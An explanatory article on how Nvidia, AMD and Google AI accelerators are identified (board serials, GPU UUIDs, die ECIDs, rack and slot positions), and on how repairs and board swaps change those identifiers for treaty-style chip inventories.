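# Identity of an AI accelerator after board swaps and component replacement

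## What is an AI accelerator made of, and why does its identity matter?

An AI accelerator is a processor for the large matrix calculations behind neural networks. Most accelerators in data centers are graphics processing units (GPUs) from Nvidia. AMD sells rival GPUs, and Google designs its own accelerators, called tensor processing units (TPUs). Training a leading AI model takes thousands of accelerators at once, which is why export officials and people who think about AI treaties want to know where they are. The obvious way to track them is a list of every accelerator by serial number, but the list becomes less accurate each time a technician repairs a server by swapping parts.

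Suppose an inspector reads the identifiers of all eight GPUs in a server, and one is not on the list that the operator declared a year ago. The operator may have replaced a failed GPU and returned it to the manufacturer, or may have moved a working GPU to an undeclared site and filled its slot with one from the gray market. The server has eight running GPUs in either case, so the inspector can't tell which happened without knowing where the original GPU went. The original chip may even still be in the server, if the declared identifier belonged to the circuit board beneath it and only the board was replaced.

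### From the die to the rack

The innermost layer is the die, a single piece of silicon cut from a wafer, which holds the circuits that do the arithmetic. Nvidia's H100, introduced in 2022, has one compute die. The later B200, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, has two, so tightly coupled that software treats them as one GPU. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), each made of several memory dies, sit next to the compute dies. A B200 has eight stacks, totaling 192 gigabytes. All of this is sealed in one package that data-center technicians do not open, so in practice a failed memory stack also takes the healthy silicon beside it out of service.

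Nvidia mounts its GPU packages in two ways. In an eight-GPU server, each package sits on its own small removable board, called a module, and the eight modules plug into one large baseboard. The H100 baseboard also carries four switch chips that connect the GPUs to each other. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a report by the South Korean cluster-software maker Lablup, describes a cluster of 63 eight-GPU servers with 504 B200s in total.

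Nvidia's 72-GPU rack, the GB200 NVL72, does not use separate modules. According to *GB200 Hardware Architecture* (Patel, Chu and Tseng, 2024), an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, its basic unit is a superchip board, known in the trade as "Bianca," that holds one Grace processor and two Blackwell GPUs. Two boards make a compute tray, a flat drawer that does the work of a server. *Case Study* (Norton, 2025), a set of slides by an Nvidia engineer, shows ten compute trays, then nine switch trays, then eight more compute trays. A February 2025 datasheet from the server maker Supermicro lists 72 GPUs and 36 Grace processors for the whole rack.

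| Layer | Eight-GPU server (B200) | 72-GPU rack (GB200) |
|---|---|---|
| Compute dies | 16 | 144 |
| Memory stacks | 64 | 576 |
| Packages | 8 | 72 |
| Boards directly under the packages | 8 modules | 36 superchip boards |
| Baseboards | 1 | none |
| Compute trays | none | 18 |
| Servers | 1 | 18 (each tray acts as one) |

Each of these counts holds for only one configuration. Patel and colleagues also list a version that spreads the 72 GPUs over two racks, and another with one processor and one GPU per board, which they expected Meta to use. So an inspector must know the board type to infer the number of GPUs from the number of boards. Nvidia did keep the 72-GPU layout for its next generation, Vera Rubin NVL72, which was in early bring-up when Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026) reviewed it in July 2026 in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72*. Google uses a different layout, with four TPUs per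 host computer and 2,304 hosts in a full Ironwood supercomputer, for a total of 9,216 TPUs (*Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood*, 2026).

The word "chip" is therefore ambiguous. To a semiconductor engineer it means a die. To most buyers it means the package or the module, since the module is what they receive. Nvidia also uses "superchip" for a processor and its GPUs together. A treaty that allowed a country 144 chips could therefore allow it one GB200 rack if the drafters meant dies, two if they meant packages, or four if they meant superchips. Blackwell is not unusual in splitting its computing among several dies. AMD's MI350X uses chiplets, which are small dies that work together in one package, and *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) lists "multi-chiplet memory-access faults" among the problems Meta's engineers had to solve on it.

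The ambiguity matters more for identity than for counting because some parts are easier to separate than others. Two dies in one package stay together for life. Two packages on one superchip board stay together until someone with the right equipment separates them, and a module can be removed from its baseboard in an afternoon. An inspector can use one layer's number to learn about the layers above it only as long as nobody has taken them apart.

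### What the list is for

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how governments might keep track of accelerators under a treaty. Inspectors first establish where the chips are, either from operators' declarations and a physical count or by monitoring the factories that make them. They then keep those chips under watch, for instance with security cameras, so that none leaves its declared data center.

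Scher and Thiergart want inspectors to watch both chips and data centers, but they expect chips to be the more reliable target. They argue that advances in distributed training will let many data centers work as one, so a violator would not need to build a single conspicuous site, and that a hidden data center may be hard to find. They add that chips come from a narrow supply chain that governments can monitor, and are closer to the activity that a treaty would restrict.

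By counting accelerators, an inspector can establish that a hall holds 5,000 of them today, but not that they are the same 5,000 as last year. An operator could send the good ones elsewhere and fill their slots with old or dead ones, or present accelerators that a different inspector counted in another hall the week before. A serialized inventory, which lists each accelerator under a unique identifier, closes these gaps. The operator can use it to show that every declared accelerator is still present and that none has been counted twice. If an accelerator has been swapped out, inspectors will be unable to find its identifier, and if it has been shown twice, they will find the same identifier recorded in two places.

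The list also supports a more ambitious check. Scher and Thiergart discuss "compute accounting," in which a data center records what its chips have done and then shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run. This works only if the list of chips is complete, because the hours of a missing accelerator would not be counted.

Scher and Thiergart assume that the party trying to cheat is a capable, well-funded state. Such an adversary will look for times when an inspector expects serial numbers to change, such as during repairs. A list of serial numbers shows changes that a plain count would miss, but an honest repair and a diversion look the same on it, with one number gone and one number new.

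Large operators already keep such lists for their own purposes. According to *Aurora* (2025), the central database for the Aurora supercomputer at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States combines a real-time inventory of components with records of failures and maintenance. Under a treaty, outsiders would also need reason to believe such records.

### How often accelerators fail, and how often someone replaces one

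How suspicious an unexpected identifier is depends partly on how often identifiers change for innocent reasons. Operators have published a lot about failures but very little about replaced parts, and the two are easy to confuse. In 2024, Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training Llama 3 on up to 16,384 H100s. This often-quoted figure counts the times the job stopped and doesn't show how many GPUs Meta removed from the data center.

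Meta's newer figures have the same limit. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day on a recurring job with about 32,000 GPUs, which would be about nine a day if each server held eight GPUs. Hardware-related failures accounted for 78% of the interruptions. High-bandwidth memory accounted for the most, with 155, followed by devices on the PCIe bus, the standard link between a processor and its peripherals, with 122. Faults in the GPUs' computing circuits accounted for 50. The paper uses "finding a replacement GPU" to mean that the scheduler moves the work to a standby elsewhere in the cluster, without moving any hardware.

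Many faults can be fixed without physical repair. Nvidia's driver reports them under numbered codes called XIDs, which indicate the remedy. In Lablup's scheme, a contained memory error requires only restarting the program. A fault on NVLink, the connection between GPUs, calls for a GPU reset, and a GPU that has "fallen off the bus," meaning that the server can no longer reach it, calls for a reboot. When a row of memory cells goes bad, the GPU marks it and substitutes a spare row at the next reset. Replacement is considered only if that process fails; Lablup cites a threshold of eight uncorrectable remappings in one memory bank. Restarts, resets, reboots and row substitutions take time, but they don't change any identifiers. On Delta, a research system at the University of Illinois, one uncorrectable memory error kept a server out of use for 19 hours and ended with a reset.

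The share of failures that a restart or reset fixes depends on which events are counted. In *Fast Recovery for LLM Serving via Decoupled Device Memory Lifetime in Dynamo*, Saereesitthipitak, Feigin and colleagues (2026) recorded 5,762 restarts of programs that serve AI models over 18 weeks on one of Nvidia's own clusters, which had 783 B200s and 135 smaller RTX PRO 6000s. In 4,443 of these restarts, or 77%, the program came back on the same GPUs, the server lost no GPU in the meantime, and no serious hardware error code appeared on that machine in the same week. The other 1,319 were ambiguous. Three further episodes required a GPU reset. Software crashes dominate this count, which makes the hardware look robust.

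Counts based on failed training jobs are less favorable. *Leto* (2026), a paper on recovering from such failures, cites 19 large jobs at ByteDance in which restarting on the same hardware fixed only 22.7% of failures, and a separate 256-GPU study in which restarting the training processes could resolve 73%. The remaining failures can't all be counted as broken parts, because *Leto*'s "fatal" category combines hardware that needs a reset, a repair or a replacement. Maintenance tickets are also a poor proxy for broken parts. In *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings*, Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2026) sorted the tickets from a ByteDance cluster of more than 1,000 GPUs and found that 41% were for hardware, 13% for the facility and 46% for software. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that automation resolved 89 of 99 failures in one deployment, but this figure describes how recoveries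 went, not how often failures occur.

The best public evidence on physically replaced GPUs comes from the Delta supercomputer. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) covers 146 days of its H100s, up to March 2025, and 895 days of its A100s, the previous generation. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) adds a year with 128 second-hand V100s, which are older still. Eight of the 58 incidents it reports needed a new part: five processors, two network cards and one GPU.

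| Fleet | GPUs | Period | Logged events | GPUs replaced | Replaced per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delta H100 (Cui and colleagues) | 608 | 146 days | 1,821 errors | 2 | 0.8% (0.1–3.0%) |
| Delta A100 (Cui and colleagues) | 448 | 895 days | 14,821 errors | 4 | 0.4% (0.1–0.9%) |
| V100 (*DumpsterCluster*) | 128 | 1 year | 58 incidents | 1 | 0.8% (0.02–4.4%) |

The last column is calculated from the published counts. The ranges in brackets are 95% intervals, which assume that replacements occur at random and at a steady rate. They are wide because the whole table is based on seven replaced GPUs. Still, the rates are roughly similar across the three fleets, and replacements were far rarer than errors in all of them. About one H100 was replaced for every 900 logged errors. At 0.4% to 0.8% a year, an operator with 100,000 GPUs would replace one or two a day.

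The true figure for a new AI cluster may well be higher, partly because its GPUs may be used more heavily. The H100s at Delta, a university system, averaged 41% utilization, whereas Lablup's B200s stayed above 99% during stable training. New hardware also fails early. In a draft of the Delta study that covered 848 GPUs of the A100's generation, most of the uncorrectable memory errors occurred in the testing phase and came from a handful of GPUs, which Cui and colleagues thought the operators had probably replaced. If that pattern is general, an inventory goes out of date fastest in its first months, just after inspectors have taken their baseline. IBM's experience also suggests a higher figure. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM's report that its AI clusters had hardware failure rates of 2% to 5% a month, with many failures requiring repair by the vendor. That figure includes hardware other than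 GPUs, so it can't be compared directly with Delta's.

The largest operators surely know their own replacement rates. Meta tracks a "hardware-swap rate" for its Nvidia and AMD fleets, and *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* reports that the AMD machines are converging on the Nvidia level on that and other measures. But no one seems to have published a replacement rate for a fleet of that size, or for any number of GB200 racks.

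Even the good data tracks slots rather than individual GPUs. Cui and colleagues identify a GPU by its server and its address on the PCIe bus, according to a footnote in the Delta study. This is sensible for reliability statistics, but a new GPU inherits the error history of the one it replaced. A log kept this way would show nothing unusual in the inspector's server, because the same eight addresses would appear before and after.

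Some operators see even less of the repair process. Modal, a company that rents more than 20,000 GPUs from the big cloud providers, doesn't try to recover a faulty GPU. *Keeping 20,000 GPUs healthy* (Belotti and Chang, 2025) explains that Modal takes the entire host out of service, then discards or reinstalls it. Any later replacement of parts is left to the cloud provider. A tenant like Modal would be poorly placed to keep a treaty inventory because the GPUs it rents change constantly. Owners may depend on outsiders too. *SIGMA* (2025) found that on a cluster of about 2,000 early-production accelerators, the wait for outside servicing was the main limit on how fast servers returned to work.

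Replacing hardware can cause failures when records are still tied to the old hardware, as happened on Lablup's cluster. On one server, a GPU's memory went through 254 row remappings in 55 days, all for errors that the hardware had corrected, and the GPU never raised an XID code. The server then stopped detecting the GPU, and the operators replaced it on November 17, 2025. Lablup also reports that nobody had renewed the GPU licenses after a hardware replacement, so the affected servers could not rejoin the pool and a 60-server training job failed to restart for hours. The operators fixed this by switching to floating licenses, which are not tied to a particular machine.

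## Which identifiers does an accelerator carry, and where is each one stored?

An Nvidia data-center GPU has about a dozen numbers that an operator could copy into an inventory. Some belong to the silicon, and others to the board beneath it, the rack around it or the whole product line. Nvidia describes several as "unique" and two as "immutable." But even a number that never changes won't stay with the chip if it belongs to the board and a repairer separates the two.

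Most public definitions of these identifiers come from two Nvidia documents. The manual for nvidia-smi, the command-line tool administrators use to monitor GPUs, explains each field the tool prints. *Device Queries* covers NVML, the programming library beneath that tool. It also lists which GPU generations support each field and, in a few cases, where the hardware stores the value.

### The printed label and the board serial number

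Nvidia puts a sticker with a serial number and a bar code on every GPU board. In *How to Locate the Serial Number of an NVIDIA GPU*, Nvidia (2023) shows it on the rear plate of a plug-in card, near the bracket, but says the position varies by model. Anyone who can see the sticker can read it without power or software, even if the accelerator has failed. On an eight-GPU server, though, the modules sit under heat sinks inside a closed case, so an inspector would normally have to ask the operator to shut the server down and open it.

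Stickers are also easy to move. In *Nvidia gpu serial numbers*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, one user asks what would stop a customer from peeling the sticker off a working card, putting it on a broken one and claiming on the warranty. Another user guesses in reply that manufacturers may have their own hidden markings.

Software can also read the serial number. Nvidia defines the value that nvidia-smi reports as matching the number printed on the board, so an inspector can compare the two. An administrator can get the number by running nvidia-smi or, on Windows, by opening the Nvidia Control Panel. Many servers also have a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that manages the hardware even when the main operating system is off. Nvidia explains how to get the serial number through the controllers in Dell, HPE and Lenovo servers, and through Redfish, a standard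 web interface to such controllers. It cautions that some servers have no controller and that some controllers can't list GPU serial numbers.

The board's serial number is very probably stored in the InfoROM, a small persistent store on the GPU board for configuration and state data. Nvidia doesn't say this directly, but it limits the serial-number query to "all products with an inforom" and states that the board's part number is stored there.

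Consistent with this, the forum users report that their Tesla and Quadro boards, Nvidia's older data-center and workstation lines, return a serial number, while GeForce gaming boards always seem to return "N/A." One user points out that many companies make GeForce boards and would have to coordinate their numbering. An inventory that included gaming cards would therefore need another identifier.

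The InfoROM is rewritable flash memory. Nvidia-smi has commands to change a GPU's power limit, clock speeds and memory settings, but none to change its serial number, so an ordinary administrator can't use it to alter the number by accident or on a whim. A determined forger might still be able to change it, since Nvidia's factory must have some tool that writes the number.

The InfoROM also keeps some history, which could help an inspector who doubts a serial number. It records the total time the GPU has had Nvidia's driver loaded, and it supports a lifetime count of memory errors, which nvidia-smi cannot clear on the A100's generation and later. If the recorded time was 20,000 hours at the baseline inspection and is 3,000 hours a year later, either the board is a different one or someone has tampered with its InfoROM. Because the history is stored on the board, it can't show whether the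 silicon mounted there is still the original.

### Why a list of serial numbers can undercount

Nvidia's manual describes both the serial number and the GPU UUID as "globally unique" and "immutable." It also recommends against selecting a GPU by serial number, because the number "might be shared between multiple GPUs on the same board." These statements can both be true if each serial number permanently identifies one board, which may hold more than one GPU.

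The Tesla K10, an old data-center card that Nvidia uses as an example in its NVML documentation, had two GPUs. If both reported the card's serial number, a list of 100 K10s by serial number would have 100 entries for 200 GPUs. The GB200 superchip board also has two GPUs, so a list based only on serial numbers might miss half the GPUs in a GB200 rack.

Nvidia's manuals do not specify whether the two GPUs on a GB200 board report the same serial number. The two GPUs on a board might do so in the next generation, Rubin. Nvidia's description of a Rubin power-management feature refers to "two binned GPU parts within the same module," and Nvidia describes the value returned by the serial-number query as the "board/module serial number." If "module" means the superchip board in both places, the two GPUs would share a serial number. An inspector could settle the question by reading the serial numbers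 of all four GPUs in one compute tray.

When two GPUs on one board share a serial number, an asset database can undercount them even if the operator is honest. These databases often require each serial number to be unique, so the software may reject the second GPU or overwrite the first. If the database accepts both, the operator appears to have cheated by presenting one accelerator twice. A dishonest operator could exploit this ambiguity by declaring a two-GPU board as a single GPU to keep the second out of any compute accounting.

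Operators still have good reasons to organize their records by serial number. Dell's *PowerEdge*, a support article last modified in July 2025, describes how a technician finds a failing GPU in a server with ten GPUs. The customer's nvidia-smi output shows which GPU has memory errors. The technician then looks up that GPU's serial number in the server's hardware report, which gives the slot. Dell notes that the UUID would also work but finds the serial number easier to search for.

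The remedy is to list each GPU under its own UUID and record the board serial number in a separate field. NVML also has a function that reports whether two GPUs are on the same physical board, so an inspector can tell a shared board from a duplicated entry. The similarly named "board ID" doesn't help, because the driver assigns it and Nvidia doesn't guarantee that it will stay the same after a reboot.

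### The GPU UUID and the PDI

Nvidia defines the GPU UUID, a string of hexadecimal digits in five parts, as the identifier of the GPU. It does not match anything printed on the board. NVML can return it for every Nvidia product, including gaming cards that have no readable serial number. The PDI, or Per Device Identifier, is a shorter value with a similar purpose. Nvidia states that it "provides uniqueness guarantee for the GPU" and supports it on the Pascal generation, introduced in 2016, and all later generations.

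Nvidia's manuals don't specify whether the UUID or the PDI is tied to the silicon, which matters for repairs. A UUID derived from fuses in the die would follow the GPU package to a new board, while one read from the InfoROM would stay with the old board. Even the page for the PDI, Nvidia's *nvmlPdi_v1_t Struct Reference*, adds only that the PDI is a 64-bit value.

Nvidia calls the serial number the board's and the UUID the GPU's, which is slight evidence that the UUID is stored in the silicon. But a board could also store a separate UUID for each of its GPUs. The UUID's format doesn't settle the question either. One user in the forum thread posted the UUID of a Tesla K20Xm, an accelerator from the early 2010s. Its third part begins with "e," where the internet standard for UUIDs puts a version number, and no version "e" exists. So Nvidia apparently didn't use one of the standard methods,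 such as generating a random number and marking it as random. The UUID could still be a scrambled form of a value fused into the chip or a number assigned at the factory.

A programmer could look for the step that forms the UUID in the source code of Nvidia's open Linux kernel driver, which Nvidia publishes with every release. Another way to check is to read the UUID and PDI, have a repair shop move the package to another board, and read them again. Until one of these methods gives an answer, an inventory's designers should treat the claim that the UUID identifies the silicon as an assumption.

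The published source code also makes it easier to cheat, because an operator could compile an altered driver that returns the UUIDs on the declared list. An operator could also fake any other number, including the serial number, that reaches the inspector only through software the operator controls. A UUID read this way is no better evidence than the operator's own declaration. For stronger evidence, an inspector would need to run trusted software or obtain an attestation, a report that the chip signs with its own device key.

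Reading a UUID also requires a GPU that responds. When a GPU has fallen off the bus, NVML returns the error "GPU is lost" instead of the UUID. This is a problem because broken GPUs are the ones operators replace. Lablup's operators could not have read the UUID of their failed B200 through the driver once the server had stopped detecting it. They would have needed an earlier record linking the UUID to the number on the label. An inventory therefore has to collect both numbers while the accelerator is healthy.

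Administrators can divide a recent data-center GPU into several partitions, which Nvidia calls MIG devices, so that different users can share it. Each partition has its own UUID, which lasts only as long as the partition. A script that collects every UUID on a server could therefore count one divided GPU several times.

### The number in the silicon

An electronic chip ID, or ECID, identifies a single die. In *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips*, the blogger nacicankaya describes how factories write and read it, drawing on the industry standard IEEE 1149.1-2013 and material from the engineers' association IEEE-USA. TSMC is the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's dies.

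The factory writes the ECID during wafer test, when the dies are still part of one silicon wafer. A machine tests each die's circuits in turn, then sets a row of eFuses, tiny links in the circuit that it can break but not restore. The pattern of broken and intact links encodes a number, typically made up of the production lot, the wafer within that lot and the die's coordinates on the wafer. No two dies share all three. The factory does this before the die is packaged, so the number predates the module, the serial number and the sticker.

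To read the ECID, an inspector connects an adapter to the chip's test port, called JTAG, and sends an instruction that selects the register holding the ECID. The inspector then reads the register's contents one bit at a time. This doesn't require opening the chip's package, but the inspector needs physical access to the test pins on the board.

The ECID is in principle the best identifier for following a chip through a repair, because it belongs only to the die, but it is unclear whether an outsider could read it on an AI accelerator. NVML has no function that returns an ECID, and chip companies often lock the test ports of finished products because an attacker could use them to get at secrets in the chip. nacicankaya writes about processors in general and says only that he would "be surprised" if TSMC had no such identifiers. That expectation is reasonable, but it does not establish that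 an inspector with an adapter could read one from an H100.

A package with several dies presumably has several ECIDs. A B200 should have one for each of its two compute dies, plus any that the memory makers wrote into their own dies. An inventory of a GB200 rack by ECID would need 144 entries for the compute dies alone, plus a record of which two dies share each package.

An inspector who has read an ECID needs a record to compare it with. TSMC's production records would show that the die was real and when it was made, but not necessarily which module it went into, since packaging and board assembly happen later. nacicankaya suggests that TSMC publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its list of chip IDs, which would reveal any later tampering with the list without exposing it. An inspectorate would also need Nvidia's assembly records to connect that list to the serial numbers and UUIDs that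 operators use.

### Part numbers

Nvidia's software reports three part numbers, for the GPU, its board and the "FRU" (field-replaceable unit, the item that a technician swaps). Nvidia calls each of these "unique" as well, but every unit of a product has the same part number.

Part numbers can't distinguish a returned GPU from a diverted one, but they help detect crude substitution. If an operator replaced an H100 with a cheaper model, the part number would reveal the swap unless the operator had falsified the number. Nvidia says the board part number is stored in the InfoROM, but its manuals don't give a location for the other two part numbers. A management controller may also report part numbers.

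### Numbers for the baseboard and the rack

The baseboard of an eight-GPU server has its own serial number. The management controller usually reads it from a small memory chip on the board and can report it through Redfish. The baseboard stays in place when a technician swaps a GPU module, so its serial number can't show whether the eight GPUs are still the same.

The sample Redfish output in Nvidia's serial-number guide gives the same serial number, 0321719078904, for the baseboard, the complete eight-GPU product and a GPU module labeled "GPU_SXM_1". The baseboard and the GPU also have the same production date. The repeated number is most likely an example value pasted into each entry, so it is not evidence that real baseboards share serial numbers with their modules.

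The sample has separate entries for the "GPU device" and the "GPU board," each with its own part number, but only the device entry has a serial number. After a repair, an inspector would want the GPU's identifier reported separately from the board's serial number, and a controller that filled in both entries completely could do this.

From the Blackwell generation on, a GPU can also report its location in a larger system, including a chassis serial number, a slot number and a tray index. Nvidia describes the chassis serial number as that of "the chassis containing this GPU," with 13 characters on Blackwell. "Chassis" here probably means the whole rack, because an older version of the same data structure has a 13-character identifier for "the rack containing this GPU" in the equivalent place. If so, all 72 GPUs in a GB200 rack report the same chassis number. In Redfish, however, the sample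 output lists a single GPU module as a "chassis." An inventory form with a box marked "chassis serial" would therefore collect a mixture of the two kinds of serial number unless it specified which one to enter.

The slot number and tray index both give a compute tray's position in the rack, but only the slot number counts switch trays, so an inspector who confused the two could open the wrong tray. In a GB200 rack, for example, nine switch trays follow the first ten compute trays, so the eleventh compute tray would be in the twentieth slot if Nvidia numbers the trays in physical order.

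The module ID distinguishes the GPUs within a tray or server. Nvidia defines it as unique on a given baseboard, so every eight-GPU server can reuse the same values. Nvidia sets it to 0 for products that don't use module IDs. The PCI bus ID, the address that the Delta researchers used to track failures, also identifies only a position. Nvidia warns that PCI information may change when someone adds, removes or moves a card.

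Position numbers can't identify an accelerator, but an inventory should still include them because an inspector can use them to find the right location and to help detect a replacement. If the UUID is new but the chassis, tray and module ID are unchanged, something has changed at that position, and the inspector can ask the operator for the record of that repair.

### AMD, Huawei and Google

AMD's engineers have been more explicit than Nvidia's manuals about where a GPU's UUID might come from. In May 2021, AMD engineer Jiawei Gu proposed that the company's Linux driver report a standard UUID derived from the GPU's unique serial number, which is available from the Vega10 generation onward. In *drm/amdgpu*, a mailing-list discussion of the proposal, Nieto (2021), also at AMD, argued against generating a random UUID for GPUs without such a number, because any application could do that itself.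 He preferred that the driver provide nothing, as it already did for the existing "unique_id" field. This is the right choice for an inventory, since a random UUID would look like an identity without being tied to any hardware.

AMD's *rsmi_device_identifiers_t Struct Reference* documents a set of identifiers in the company's management library that does not include a serial number. The set consists of a card index, a position on the PCIe bus, several numbers that the software uses internally and a partition ID. Other parts of AMD's software may well supply a serial number, but a script that relied on this set alone would record only where each GPU was.

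Before relying on any serial number for Huawei's Ascend accelerators or Google's TPUs, a registry would also need to know whether the maker's tools report separate identifiers for the chip and the board, and whether several chips can share the board's number. Sharing could matter even more for TPUs than for Nvidia's superchips. If the four TPUs on each host computer shared one board serial number, a list by serial number would miss three-quarters of them.

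### Nvidia's identifiers compared

| Identifier | What it names | Where it is stored | How to read it | Thing or position? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed label | GPU board or module | Sticker on the board | By eye or with a bar-code scanner | Thing (board) |
| Board serial number | The same board, which may hold several GPUs | Probably the InfoROM | nvidia-smi, NVML, some management controllers | Thing (board) |
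| GPU UUID | One GPU | Not stated in Nvidia's manuals | nvidia-smi or NVML, if the GPU responds | Thing (silicon or board unclear) |
| PDI | One GPU | Not stated in Nvidia's manuals | nvidia-smi or NVML, from Pascal on | Thing (silicon or board unclear) |
| ECID | One die | eFuses in the die | Adapter on the test port, if the maker left it open | Thing (die) |
| Part numbers | A product | InfoROM for the board's; not stated for the others | nvidia-smi, some management controllers | Neither (a type of product) |
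| Baseboard serial number | The baseboard | Probably a memory chip on the baseboard | Management controller | Thing (baseboard) |
| Chassis serial number | Apparently the rack | Not stated; the surrounding system supplies it | nvidia-smi or NVML, from Blackwell on | Thing (rack), but only a location for the GPU |
| Slot number and tray index | A place in the rack | Not stated; the surrounding system supplies them | nvidia-smi or NVML, from Blackwell on | Position |
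| Module ID | A place on the baseboard or in the server | Not stated | nvidia-smi or NVML | Position |
| PCI bus ID | An address on the PCIe bus | The server assigns it at startup | nvidia-smi, NVML or the operating system | Position |

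## Which identifiers change when a part is replaced?

When a technician replaces a part, that part's identifiers leave the server with it. In an inventory that tracks GPUs by serial number, replacing one module changes the identity of one GPU. Replacing the baseboard alone changes no GPU's identity, even though the technician removes all eight GPUs from the server during the work. Replacing the baseboard and its modules together changes all eight identities.

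Server makers stock GPU modules and boards as separate parts. Lenovo's *Parts list* for an eight-GPU B200 server has separate entries for the "GPU and heat sink module," the "GPU baseboard," the "GPU complex" (the baseboard with its eight modules attached) and the "system board," which holds the server's main processors. Lenovo also lists the GPU and the baseboard separately for its B300 server. If a log entry says "GPU board replaced," an inspector should therefore expect one new GPU if the part was a module, none if it was a baseboard and eight if it was a complex.

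### One module

Dell's instructions for replacing a failed H100 describe the smallest of these repairs. The technician shuts down the server, pulls out the GPU tray and undoes the four screws at the corners of the failed GPU. The technician then lifts the GPU and its heat sink, which Dell treats as one part, off the baseboard and puts the replacement in the empty socket.

This repair removes the package, its memory and the small board beneath them from the server, so the board serial number, GPU UUID, PDI and ECIDs at that position change. It doesn't matter whether Nvidia stores the UUID in the silicon or on the board, because both are replaced. The other seven GPUs, the baseboard and the server keep their numbers, so the inventory should lose one entry and gain one.

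Dell's instructions have no step for writing down the serial number of the old or the new GPU. Dell very likely records both numbers in its own warranty system, since it has to ship one part and take back the other. But an operator who followed only the repair procedure would fix the server and leave their own inventory outdated.

Position numbers can also cause confusion, because Lenovo's B200 server has three numbering schemes for the same eight sockets. A table in Lenovo's *Remove the B200 GPU baseboard* lists the socket labeled SXM 2 as slot 24 in the server's management controller and module 2 in nvidia-smi, and SXM 5 as slot 17 and module 5. A repair ticket based on the controller's error log would list slot 24, and an inspector would need the table to match it to the inventory's entry for module 2.

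### The baseboard, with the old modules moved across

If the baseboard is faulty, technicians can keep the GPUs. In Lenovo's procedure for a liquid-cooled B200 server, they remove the whole assembly from the chassis, move all eight GPUs to the new baseboard and return the assembly to the server.

When a baseboard is replaced, each module moves to the new one as a whole and keeps its serial number, UUID, PDI and ECIDs. Only the baseboard's serial number changes. If a GPU identifier also changes, the operator must explain that change to the inspector separately.

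A GPU can be missing after a baseboard replacement for a legitimate reason. Lenovo's *Install the B200 GPU baseboard* requires technicians to inspect the connectors on both the GPUs and the baseboard, and to replace any GPU whose connectors are damaged. A technician may therefore install a new baseboard and a new GPU in one visit. The operator should record these as two replacements, because "baseboard replaced" would not account for the missing GPU.

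Technicians may also reinstall the GPUs in a different order. Lenovo instructs technicians replacing a system board to label each memory module with its slot number and return it to the same slot. Its baseboard procedure has no such step for the GPUs, which look alike. If two GPUs are swapped, software that compares the inventory position by position will report two replacements when there were none. The inspector can avoid this error by comparing the full set of eight identifiers with the old set before comparing positions.

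Dell's *How to replace the GPU Base board on a PowerEdge XE9680* (2026) covers the same repair on an eight-GPU server. The technician also removes the HMC card, a management controller for the GPUs, and reinstalls it afterward, so the controller can be older than the baseboard. It presumably reads the serial number from the new baseboard, but if it saved the old number, it would keep reporting it. An operator could check by comparing the reported number with the label on the new board.

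### The whole GPU complex

Lenovo's procedure for replacing the complex starts the same way. The technician removes the covers and cooling plates, undoes the eighteen screws and lifts out the assembly. In Lenovo's *Remove the B200 GPU complex*, however, the GPUs stay on the baseboard. *Install the B200 GPU complex* shows the new complex going in whole, with its GPUs already attached.

Replacing the baseboard together with its eight GPUs changes all eight board serial numbers, all eight UUIDs and the baseboard's serial number. If only one GPU was faulty, seven healthy ones leave the data center with it. On a list of identifiers, this repair looks the same as an operator emptying the server and refilling it with GPUs from another source.

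In both repairs, a security camera trained on the rack would record two people carrying away an assembly of eight GPUs. To tell the repairs apart, an inspector would need to see what happened at the workbench or read the identifiers again once the server was running.

Lenovo doesn't explain when a technician should replace the complex rather than a single module. Replacing the complex is probably quicker and less delicate, since the technician doesn't have to remove and refit eight GPUs with torque-controlled screwdrivers. It also makes sense when nobody can tell whether a GPU or its socket has failed.

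Buyers of Nvidia's own DGX servers may have little control over how a failed GPU is replaced. Nvidia's list of parts that customers can replace themselves in a DGX B200 includes power supplies, fans, drives and network cards, but no GPU or baseboard. Customers must get an RMA number before returning anything and may install only replacements that Nvidia supplies. For the older DGX A100, a reply in the forum thread *Nvidia DGX A100 8 GPU* describes Nvidia sending a technician to swap a failed GPU tray, which was then returned in a prepaid parcel. The person who replied had not heard of just one GPU failing, so the thread doesn't show what Nvidia would do in that case.

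### The server's system board

Replacing the system board does not change any GPU identifier. The replacement matters to an inventory because the old board stored the server's serial number. The technician writes that number onto the new board, so the server keeps it.

Lenovo's *ThinkSystem SR680a V3 Hardware Maintenance Guide* (2025) describes how to replace a board in a B200 server. Before starting, the technician records the server's machine type, model, serial number, UUID (which is separate from the GPU UUIDs) and asset tag, and saves the event log to external storage. After fitting the new board, the technician updates its "vital product data," the firmware fields that hold the server's identity. Lenovo requires updating the machine type, serial number and system model, but updating the asset tag and UUID is optional. The server's ID label shows the machine type and serial number.

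The technician types in the serial number as text. Lenovo's command-line tool, OneCLI, takes a value of 8 to 10 characters and doesn't require the management controller's password when run on the server itself. The UUID command, "createuuid", takes no value, so it apparently generates a new UUID. Whether or not the technician runs that command, the server will probably report its old serial number with an unfamiliar UUID, and an inspector should expect this combination after an honest repair.

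Practice varies between models. For another Lenovo server, *Update the Vital Product Data (VPD)* gives a OneCLI command that sets the UUID to a chosen value, so a technician could carry over both the serial number and the UUID. Lenovo's menu-based tool for that server accepts a new machine type and serial number only if both fields are blank. This would prevent someone from casually overwriting a working server's identity, but Lenovo mentions no such limit for OneCLI.

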